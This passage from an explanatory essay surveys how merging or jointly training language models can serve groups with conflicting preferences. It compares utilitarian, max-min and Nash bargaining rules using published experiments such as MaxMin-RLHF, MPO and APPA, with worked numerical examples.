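A compromise should also respond sensibly to its coefficients. If a group's share rises from 40% to 50%, the merge should move somewhat towards that group, without lurching or moving away. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested this with pairs of models for opposite styles, such as polite and impolite or positive and negative. They merged each pair in many proportions and had a classifier score the resulting stories from 0 to 1.

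Politeness, formality and simplicity changed almost linearly with the coefficient. Sentiment and humor barely changed near the two ends and changed faster in the middle. The merges scored close to models trained on data mixed in the same proportions, differing by 0.05 on average. The text stayed fluent between the two parents and somewhat beyond them, but its quality fell sharply when the coefficients went below about −1 or above 2.

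These results show that merges of opposites can be orderly, but not what kind of average they produce. A model trained on half positive and half negative texts may learn a mixture, writing cheerful stories half the time and gloomy ones the other half. A merge with the same average score might do that too, or it might write neutral stories every time. The spread of the scores would distinguish the two.

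*Imprinting* (2026) applied a similar test to a moral difference, using two versions of a model trained on other models' outputs, one that avoids harm and one that accepts it. As the weights were moved in steps from the first version to the second, the rate of harmful choices rose progressively in both Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect.

Part of that rise may have come from undoing the harm-avoidance training. Moving the harm-avoiding version an equal distance towards the original model raised the harm rate by about a third of the difference between the two versions for Granite and about half for Qwen. Merging with an opponent can therefore weaken a group's values both by adding the opponent's values and by diluting the group's own. A smoothly rising rate also doesn't show whether the halfway model accepts only minor harms or unpredictably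 accepts harms of every size.

Even when values mostly agree, giving one of them more weight in a merge does not always raise its score. Using the same four adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and Lee raised each value's coefficient in turn from 0.25 to 0.4 and lowered the others to 0.2. The truthfulness score rose from 45.04 to 47.61 on one measure, but the other three values' scores fell slightly when their own coefficients were raised. The drops in honesty and helpfulness each amount to a single question on a small test, so they may be due to chance. But exact instruction-following fell from 34.94 to 32.90, which is several times the usual variation between training runs.

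Each group's satisfaction also needs its own score, because a merge that makes one group very happy and another miserable can have a good average. In Xu and colleagues' three-value experiment, the separate scores show that the honesty model did better than the merge on every value, so no set of priorities could justify choosing the merge.

Finally, the merged model must write fluent text. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merges meant to align models with diverse human preferences. They covered sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three merging methods: adding deltas, TIES, and a version of TIES that first drops part of each delta. They found that the text could break down in places even when overall performance seemed to improve. The problem is therefore not limited to small models or plain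 averaging. Developers who check only benchmark averages could miss it, so it makes sense to read the merge's worst answers too.

Merging isn't always the cause of broken text, though. When Xu and colleagues asked their models how to get away with robbing a neighbor, the plain merge produced something like a page from a legal advice website. It listed intent to keep the property permanently among the things a prosecutor must prove, then stated that the prosecutor need not prove it. But the reference model had responded to the same question with a news report about a robbery, so it was already answering poorly before any merging.

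### The missing political experiment

No published experiment seems to have merged the models of two opposed moral or political groups into one model for both and then checked it for all of these properties. The workshop study moves between an original model and an altered version of it, and *Imprinting* measures an overall rate of harm. Neither study has two groups of people judge whether the result is acceptable to them.

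Such an experiment would have to control for how each group's model acquired its views. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on the majority answers of two opposed groups, sometimes in several stages that favored different groups. Models trained differently could end up agreeing with a group equally often. It then pushed the models towards the opposing group, for example by adding a delta or training them further, and measured how often their answers flipped. When the push changed the weights, a model's stability depended on whether later training had reversed its first preference. Two parent models that agree with their groups equally often before a merge may therefore not retain those views equally well after it.

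Models fine-tuned toward opposing political views, the kind needed to test a merge of conflicting politics, have existed for some time. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes three versions of GPT-3.5: LeftWingGPT, trained on publications such as *The New Yorker*; RightWingGPT, trained on publications such as *National Review*; and DepolarizingGPT, meant to sit between them. DepolarizingGPT was trained on texts from a think tank that promotes a synthesis of political values, not made by merging the other two. A merge would have required the models' weights, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let users download.

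With open-weight models, a researcher could make all three versions and compare the middle one with a merge of the other two. Both might score at the center on a political questionnaire. But a model can get that score by giving moderate answers throughout, or by giving left-wing answers to half the questions and right-wing answers to the rest, so the researcher would have to look at the individual answers to tell which the merge had done.

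## Should a merge serve the average person or the worst-off group?

A researcher merging a left-wing model with a right-wing one has to choose the merge coefficients. Tests can measure how well each merge serves each group, but choosing a merge requires a rule for weighing one group's gains against another's losses. Most research uses either the utilitarian rule, which is to maximize people's average welfare, or the max-min rule, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

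### What pooled training does to a minority

Ordinary preference training already follows a rule of its own, although few developers choose it deliberately. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A and 10% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, sets the odds of choosing A at e^(A's score − B's score). Odds of 9 to 1 therefore teach the reward model a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the strength of the KL penalty decides what happens to B:

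| β | Odds of A against B | Share of answers that are B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | practically none |

Only β = 1 reproduces the split among the annotators. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the minority's answer vanishes.

Training a separate model for each group preserves the minority's preference, but it doesn't solve this by itself, because the merging coefficients determine whether users ever see that preference. If each group's reward model favors that group's answer by 2.2 points, and a developer combines the two models by geometric pooling with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 to match the groups' sizes, the odds against B at β = 0.1 are still 43 million to 1. With equal coefficients, the odds are even.

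With more than two answers, pooled training can favor an answer other than the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons of random pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that an answer beats another, averaged over the other answers. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the religious reply to the grieving user first, the sympathetic question second and the secular reply third. The other 45% rank the sympathetic question first, the secular reply second and the religious reply last. The religious reply beats each alternative 55% of the time, so it averages 55%. The sympathetic question ranks highest with an average of 72.5%, because it beats the religious reply 45% of the time and the secular reply every time.

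The Borda count can therefore favor a broadly acceptable answer, but it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, showing it gains an average of 1.2 points per user, but pooled training would still teach the chatbot to leave it out. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to intensity could cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

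Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average value. The max-min rule faces a similar problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Extra information, such as how long people take to choose, can help separate the two cases.

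### Two rules for the coefficients

Write R₁(λ), R₂(λ) and so on for the average scores that each group's reward model gives to the merge with coefficients λ, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the groups' shares of the population. The two rules are then:

utilitarian: choose the λ that maximizes w₁R₁(λ) + w₂R₂(λ) + …

max-min: choose the λ that maximizes the smallest of R₁(λ), R₂(λ), …

The utilitarian and max-min rules can produce very different merges. Suppose that in the earlier model with two weights, group 1, whose reward falls less steeply, makes up 90% of users. The utilitarian rule sets the coefficients at 0.78 for group 1 and 0.22 for group 2. Compared with having its own model, group 1 then loses 0.38 points and group 2 loses 12.25. The max-min rule ignores group sizes, so it gives the merge described earlier, in which both groups lose 3 points and group 2 has the larger coefficient despite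 being only a tenth of users. The average user's loss rises from 1.57 points to 3.

Utilitarians reply that the larger group is also made up of individuals, whose losses should each count as much as anyone else's. The average is also more robust than the minimum. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the average partly because one person with zero welfare keeps the minimum at zero, whatever happens to everyone else. The paper acknowledges the usual objection that an average treats a population in which half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 as no worse than one in which everyone has 0.5.

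Defenders of max-min think that a benefit to one group cannot cancel a harm to another. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces the idea in machine learning to the philosopher John Rawls, and warns that a system trained for average performance may underserve or even harm part of the population. Max-min also differs from strict equality, which a developer could achieve by making the model worse for everyone who is doing well. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows that no group has a higher error rate under max-min than under a rule that equalizes error rates across groups.

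Training on pooled data does not reliably serve either the average person or the worst-off group. *Optimal Voting* (2026) studies voting rules that award points by rank. It finds that, with many voters, the only such rule that is optimal for the worst-off voter is the veto rule, which elects the option that the fewest people rank last. The Borda count, which also awards points by rank, is therefore not optimal for that voter.

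### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to language models. They first prove that a model trained on one pooled reward must serve a group less well than that group's own model would, a result they call an impossibility theorem. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

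The theorem is a good argument against pooling, but it doesn't show that max-min avoids the problem. If two groups' best models differ, any single model must fall short for at least one of them, and max-min can only change who bears the shortfall.

Their method doesn't require developers to know who belongs to which group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each reward model on its own annotators' data, and repeat until the assignments settle.
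3. During PPO training, find the group with the lowest score, take a step that improves the model for that group, and check again.

A small experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Both preferences were easy to satisfy together because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment.

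The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and the three pairs of opposed traits from personalized soups, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. On the first pair, a pooled reward model trained on equal numbers from groups A and B predicted 66.8% of A's choices and 70.4% of B's. When A outnumbered B by 10 to 1, accuracy was 71.6% for A and 42.0% for B, which is worse than chance. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

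| Traits | Judged for | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Group A | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| | Group B | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Second pair | Group A | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| | Group B | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Third pair | Group A | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| | Group B | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

Training on the pooled reward left the outnumbered group worse off than the original model did. Max-min training prevented this and left the majority only slightly worse off. At every ratio tested, the pooled models scored at most about one point higher than the max-min model for group A.

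But the gap in the last column probably exaggerates the benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the max-min models on evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the equal-groups column, where the advantage for group B is 2 to 8 points. Each figure is also based on only 50 prompts. Because one max-min model beat the original for people who wanted opposite things, some of the improvement may come from better answers in general rather than from compromise.

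### Worst off on what scale?

To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare scores from different reward models, but preference data don't put those scores on a common scale. Suppose group A's reward model gives the religious reply 2 points and the secular reply 0, and group B's does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min rule uses each reply half the time. Adding 10 to both of A's scores wouldn't change how well they fit A's choices, which depend only on the gap between the scores. But group B would then always look worse off, so the rule would give the secular reply every time.

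Adding 10 doesn't change which reply the utilitarian rule picks, since it raises the total for both replies equally, but multiplying a group's scores can. If B's original scores double to 0 and 4, the utilitarian rule gives the secular reply every time. The max-min rule gives it only a third of the time, because B now needs fewer secular replies to reach the same average as A. Doubling B's scores therefore helps B under the utilitarian rule and hurts it under the max-min rule.

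Developers can choose a common scale by convention, but the choice affects the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' priorities after rescaling each person's list of weights to a Euclidean length of 1, and notes that one could instead make each list sum to 1. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two factors, and another cares about both equally. The average gives the first factor 2.4 times the weight of the second if the lists are rescaled by length, and 3 times if they are rescaled by sum.

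A better reply is to judge each group against what it could have had. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this by measuring distortion, which is the average welfare a group would get from its own best fixed choice of answers divided by the average welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group has lost nothing. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28 under a method that treats the population as one and 1.08 under the paper's method. That group therefore got about 78% of the welfare its own best choice would have given it under the first method, and about 93% under the second. However, the paper's method can give different groups different answers, which a single merge for everybody cannot do.

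Even this ratio requires assumptions about how strong people's preferences are. Brodkey and colleagues put everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that everyone is equally consistent. If people choose the best possible answer over the worst possible one 73% of the time, the method guarantees each group about 92% of its benchmark, given enough data. If people almost never make mistakes, the guarantee can fall to 20%. Someone who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether the difference is large or tiny, so their choices show the order of their preferences but not the strength.

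### Turning the max-min rule into coefficients

MaxMin-RLHF trains a new model. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, apply the same rule to models that already exist, which is closer to merging. Their method, mixing preference optimization, first puts the rewards on a common footing. For each prompt, it subtracts a constant from a group's scores so that the normalized reward of an answer is

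β × log(group's model probability / reference model probability)

This is the reward that Shi and colleagues recovered from a trained model, without its unknown constant. The method then searches for the model π that maximizes the lowest group score, where each score is the expected normalized reward minus the KL penalty.

Finding the lowest score is equivalent to letting an opponent choose coefficients λ that make the weighted average of the scores as low as possible. A standard theorem allows the two sides to move in the other order, so that the opponent picks λ first and the developer then picks the best model for that λ. Geometric pooling already gives the best model for any fixed λ. Only the coefficients remain unknown, and the formula for them is

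λ* = the λ that minimizes the average over prompts of log Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum, over all answers, of π₁(y)^λ₁ × π₂(y)^λ₂ × …, the total by which geometric pooling divides. In the earlier example with three replies to the grieving user, Z is 1 if either model has the whole share and 0.457 if they have equal shares. Because that example is symmetrical, equal shares give the minimum.

Nobody can add up all possible answers, so the method estimates Z from samples by an algorithm known as mirror descent:

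1. Start with equal coefficients.
2. Draw a prompt and have the reference model write a batch of answers (40 in the experiments).
3. Use the probabilities that the finished models assign to those answers to estimate how log Z would change if each coefficient rose.
4. Multiply each coefficient by a factor that is larger when raising it would lower log Z, then rescale the coefficients to sum to 1.
5. Repeat, and use the average of the coefficients from all the rounds.

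In effect, a group gains influence when its model finds the pooled model's answers unlikely.

After normalization, a group's score is −β × KL(π ‖ π_k), where π is the pooled model and π_k is the group's own model. The worst-off group is therefore the one whose model differs most from the pooled model, even if its members are happy with the answers.

This definition still rewards extreme models, though less than equal pooling does. Suppose group B's model gives the religious reply 40% of the time and the secular reply 60%. The table shows what happens as group A's model becomes more one-sided.

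| Religious replies from group A's model | From an equal pool | From MPO's pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 69% |
| 99% | 89% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 87% |

Group A would therefore still have a reason to train with a smaller β.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with an equal merge of the three models' weights. The figures are percentage win rates against the reference model, and GPT models judged the responses.

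| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Equal weight merge | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Equal weight merge | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings. But at β = 0.1, its minimum was only 1.5 points above the plain merge's, and the merge had the higher average (53.5 against 51.2). All three methods also scored below 50% on helpfulness at that setting, so someone who cared only about helpfulness would have preferred the reference model. Maximizing the minimum therefore does not ensure that everyone gains.

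Protecting the worst-off can also leave one objective's model with almost no weight in the merge. In one run, the humor model's coefficient fell to about zero because the harmlessness model was already humorous enough.

MPO needs no reinforcement learning once the separate models exist, whereas MaxMin-RLHF needs reward models and a new training run. Wang and colleagues describe the saving in computation as significant but report no computing times. Like any pooling method, MPO also has to keep every model in memory.

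### Why the guarantee doesn't cover merged weights

MPO pools answer probabilities, and its proof depends on that. If a developer uses λ* to average the models' weights instead, the result is generally a different model, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will be good for the worst-off group.

The obstacle is the step where the two sides swap order. The swap works because the objective is concave in the answer probabilities, so a mixture of two models scores at least as well as the average of their scores. For prediction errors, *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) states a corresponding condition: the max-min problem reduces to a search for group coefficients if the loss and the set of available models are both convex. But a neural network's score is not concave in its weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*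 (2026) gives a similar reason for analyzing a model's effects on people instead of its parameters: welfare is linear in the effects but not in the parameters.

Developers can still apply the max-min rule to merges by trial and error, as with a rewarded soup, keeping the merge whose lowest group score is highest. This finds the best merge among those they tried, but does not show whether another kind of model would have served the worst-off group better. The number of merges to test also grows quickly as groups are added. With ten groups and weights set in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378.

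Correcting a merged model can make it less lopsided. *HR-Merge* (2026) corrects merges of models trained for different tasks, and the correction raised the score of the worst task in all twelve settings. In one merge of 20 models, the worst task rose from 68% to 81% of the accuracy of the model trained for it. When groups want opposite answers, though, a correction that helps one group will often hurt another, which need not happen with tasks.

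### Between the average and the minimum

Serving the average person and serving the worst-off group are two ends of a range of rules. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies rules in between, including some that allow inequality when little is at stake but allow less of it as the stakes rise. In model merging, such a rule might serve the average person on matters of style and protect the worst-off group on medical advice.

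*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) varies each group's influence during training. It keeps a running record of how well the model has matched each group and gives the most influence to the groups with the worst records. If one group's record is 0.8 and another's is 0.7, the second gets 73% of the influence. Every group keeps some influence, and the system returns to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

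The team compared this with always using the average score and always using the lowest. They trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion weights, to predict how people in different countries, or in different US demographic groups, would answer survey questions. Each cell in the table gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score. Higher is better, and the last four rows use a stricter measure than the first.

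| Test | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries, share choosing each option | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Gemma, countries, ranking of options | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries, ranking of options | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Gemma, US groups, ranking of options | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
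| Llama, US groups, ranking of options | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA usually had the best average and worst-group scores. The minimum rule is meant to help the worst-off group, but it sometimes failed to do so. In the first row, it left that group slightly worse off than the average rule did, perhaps because each training step uses no information from the other groups. It did best in some comparisons, including the worst-group score in the last row. On another test of US groups, the smallest model averaged 0.823 under the minimum rule and 0.780 under APPA.

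APPA's reported improvement of up to 28% for the worst group matches the second row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. But the original Gemma model had already scored 0.434 for its worst group. Fine-tuning on each question's most popular answer lowered that to 0.329 before the three rules were applied, so APPA's final score was only 6% above the original model's. The groups' "preferences" also came from a model that predicts survey answers, and the same model was used for both training and testing.

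APPA trains one model rather than merging several. A developer could imitate it by raising the coefficient of the group a merge serves worst and then testing again. This might not work reliably, because in Kim and Lee's experiments, raising a value's coefficient lowered its score for three of the four values.

### When one group controls the result

The max-min rule maximizes the score of whichever group is lowest, so a mistake about that group affects everyone. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few examples to learn what its members wanted, so the rule optimized for the wrong preferences.

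The same team proved that, in its setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one with the flattest preferences, meaning its best model spreads probability most evenly over the possible answers. A group can look worst off because its members care little or disagree among themselves. Training would then keep prioritizing a group that no answer can please very much. Measuring each group's loss against its own best model reduces this problem, because an indifferent group can lose only a little.

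For small groups, Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's data to learn the traits that all groups share, and each group's own data only to learn how much it values each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The method should work best when a minority values the shared traits differently, and less well when the minority wants something that is missing from other groups' data.

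Another option is to collect better data from the people whose preferences the model predicts least accurately. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to predict how simulated people would choose between answers, then obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons. Two settings determine whose comparisons get true labels. One gives extra priority to a group the developer chooses, and the other, ρ, controls how strongly the system favors people whose preferences are poorly represented so far. With no priority group, ρ = 1 maximizes average label quality, and as ρ becomes very negative the system approaches the max-min rule. At ρ = −5, improving the labels of someone whose quality score is 0.8 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equal improvement for someone at 0.9.

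With no priority group, changing ρ from 1 to −5 improved label quality for the worst-represented tenth of people by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. After training, the models' accuracy scores differed by at most 0.13 points across four versions of the rule. Choosing comparisons where the AI's guesses were likely to be wrong, instead of at random, improved the scores by at least 0.37 points. In this experiment, learning people's preferences accurately mattered more than the choice between the average and the minimum. The rule may matter more for merging when preferences conflict, because a merge often has to serve one group worse to serve another better, whereas improving one person's labels doesn't make another person's worse.

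### Who defines the groups?

Max-min protects only the groups that someone has defined. A merge can serve women and men equally well, and rich and poor people equally well, but still serve poor women badly. Even when the groups are learned from data, the developer partly decides what they are. Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but the team had built the data from two groups and set the procedure to find two.

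The choice also affects how much power each group has. If a utilitarian merge counts every group equally, splitting a group into two identical halves doubles its influence. Counting people instead of groups avoids this. Such a split doesn't affect max-min, because the lowest score stays the same, but a small faction with unusual demands can gain a great deal of influence under max-min by persuading the developer to list it separately.

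Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee holds for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap, and the data it requires grows only slowly with the number of groups. Developers could therefore list women, poor people and poor women as three groups. The smallest group sets the practical limit, because halving its share of the population doubles the number of people the developer has to sample.

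Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to protect minorities without identifying them. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, reflecting how much people are likely to disagree about it, and a cautious developer can judge the answer by the bottom of that range. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model had no information about which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging answers by the lowest 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The developer still has to choose the cutoff, which determines how few people can block an answer that everyone else likes.

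## Can groups bargain over how a merge is made?

The utilitarian and max-min rules both require putting different groups' scores on a common scale, but bargaining theory has a rule that doesn't. It treats the merge coefficients as the terms of a deal that any group can refuse, and evaluates each deal by how much every group gains compared with refusing.

### Nash's bargaining problem

The mathematician John Nash set out the problem in the early 1950s. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, summarize it. There is a set of feasible outcomes, each of which gives every group a score, and a disagreement point, which is what each group gets if they reach no agreement. At least one outcome must be better than the disagreement point for everybody, or there is nothing to bargain over. Nash wanted a rule for choosing the outcome that meets four conditions:

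1. Pareto optimality. The chosen outcome is on the Pareto front.
2. Symmetry. Swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing an option that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice.
4. Invariance to scale. Multiplying all of one group's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choice.

Only one rule meets all four. If u₁ is group 1's score and d₁ its score at the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is:

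choose the outcome that maximizes (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × …

Only outcomes that every group prefers to disagreement are eligible. Adding 10 to all of a group's scores also adds 10 to its disagreement point, so its gain stays the same. Doubling its scores doubles the product for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. The changes of scale that changed the results of the utilitarian and max-min rules in the earlier examples therefore have no effect here. Each group's scores still have to show how much it prefers one option to another, but nobody has to compare a point for group A with a point for group B.

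The proof assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that any average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. The scores of merged models may not form a convex set. If one merge gives two groups gains of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9, the products are equal, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. Letting the groups toss a coin between the merges fixes this, since each group then has an expected gain of 0.6.

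Nash's rule also has some support as a prediction of what bargainers will agree to. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points to models in which impatient parties take turns making offers and reach the same outcome as Nash's rule.

The third and fourth conditions are open to objection. If a group's favorite merge becomes unavailable, the best outcome it could hope for is worse, yet under the third condition it gets the same deal as before. The fourth discards information that sometimes matters morally, such as how much more the poorer users of the college-admissions chatbot would gain than the others would lose.

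### Choosing between three merges

Suppose a developer has three candidate merges, and each group would get 0 if there were no agreement.

| Merge | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.20 | **1.10** | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 | **0.27** | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | **0.50** |

Maximizing the sum of the groups' gains leads to the first merge, maximizing their product leads to the second, and the max-min rule leads to the third. Under the product rule, percentage changes in the gains matter. Moving from the second merge to the first would raise group 1's gain by 50% but cut group 2's by 56%, and moving from the second to the third would raise group 2's gain by 11% but cut group 1's by 17%, so either move would lower the product.

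The symmetry condition gives both groups the same influence whatever their size. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses a version that raises each group's score to the power of its share of the population. The first merge then wins if group 1 makes up more than two-thirds of the population.

Now suppose group 1 would get 0.4 without an agreement, while group 2 would still get 0. Group 1's gains from the three merges fall to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the products are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, and the rule switches to the first merge. None of the merges has changed. Group 1 gets a better deal only because it has less to lose by walking away. (If the groups could also agree to a lottery, the best deal would use the first merge 57% of the time and the second 43%.)

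### What happens if the groups don't agree?

The result therefore depends on the fallback, and there are at least three candidates for what it should be in a merge.

One is the reference model, since both groups could keep using it. It is easy to score with each group's reward model, but it can rule out merges that other methods recommend. Suppose that in the earlier example with two weights, the reference model is at (0, 0), where it scores −2 for group 1 and −13 for group 2. The table shows how much each group gains over it.

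| Merge | Coefficients (group 1, group 2) | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coefficients | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| Equal losses (max-min) | 0.39, 0.61 | −1.00 | 10.00 |
| Lowest average loss | 0.29, 0.71 | −2.08 | 11.37 |
| Largest product of gains | 0.65, 0.35 | 1.01 | 4.62 |

Group 1 would have no reason to accept any of the first three. The Nash solution gives it the larger coefficient because the reference model already suits it fairly well. In practice, reference models aren't neutral. If they have the secular lean that Zhang and colleagues found in language models, secular users will have the stronger fallback because of what was in the training data.

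Another possible fallback is each group's own model. If that model is the best available for its group, no merge can improve on it, so both groups would accept a shared model only if it saved money or brought some other benefit. If group 1's own model would be worth 1.0 to it but would cost the equivalent of 0.6 to train and run, its fallback is 0.4, as in the example above. A group that can't afford its own model has a fallback of 0 and gets a worse deal, so bargaining makes the merge reflect differences in wealth.

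The groups might also get no service at all if they fail to agree. In *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular market. They bargain over how to share the revenue, and both normally get nothing if talks fail. The company that adapts the model can get a share even when the companies' costs differ greatly, because it can refuse a deal. Revenue is easy to compare with nothing, but preference data rarely include comparisons between an answer and no answer, so a reward model can't measure how bad it would be for a group to have no service.

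### Do people agree with the product rule?

Moore and colleagues tested whether the product matches people's idea of a compromise. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department was choosing between three proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

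The main test used 18 scenarios in which the product and sum rules disagreed. Participants saw either the numbers alone or the numbers with one or two kinds of chart, and 102 people took part in each version. With numbers alone, they chose the product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With charts, including those designed to make the sum easy to see, the product's proposal got between 145 and 165 answers and the sum's between 24 and 38. Guessing would have given each about 72. The team also found a strong preference for the product over the max-min rule.

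The version without charts is weaker evidence than it looks. When both rules favored the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers chose it, so many participants probably didn't work through the numbers. The question also asked for the "best compromise", which may discourage people from choosing a proposal that gives one group almost nothing. Most importantly for merging, every group had the same fallback. The study therefore supports using the product to balance gains, but it doesn't show whether people think a group with a better alternative deserves a better deal.

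The choice of rule may also matter less often than these scenarios suggest. When the team applied both rules to existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 cases about self-driving cars.

An experiment with real disagreements found no reliable effect. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion weights then wrote 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions to choose a statement.

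The team used a family of welfare functions in which one parameter, α, sets how strongly to avoid inequality. At α = 0 the function is the average, at α = 1 it is equivalent to the product, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the minimum. Unlike a full Nash bargain, it has no disagreement point. The team also assumed that one person's scores could be compared with another's.

When the system used the average, people preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. In 41% of cases where the group had started out divided, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement. But switching to the product or the minimum made no reliable difference to the average agreement or to the agreement of the most reluctant member. One likely reason is that the model had seen the group's opinions before writing, so most of the 16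 statements were already attempts at a compromise.

However, when the team silently withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of members whose opinions the model received. Similarly, if a developer's candidate merges are all nearly the same, the rule for choosing between them will hardly matter, and which groups' models go into the merge will matter more.

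*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to treat the rule as a social choice. It mainly uses the product to train a model on several parties' preferences, but proves that the average and the minimum have the same statistical learning rate. Developers therefore can't justify choosing one of these rules by saying the others need much more data.

### Bargaining between gradients

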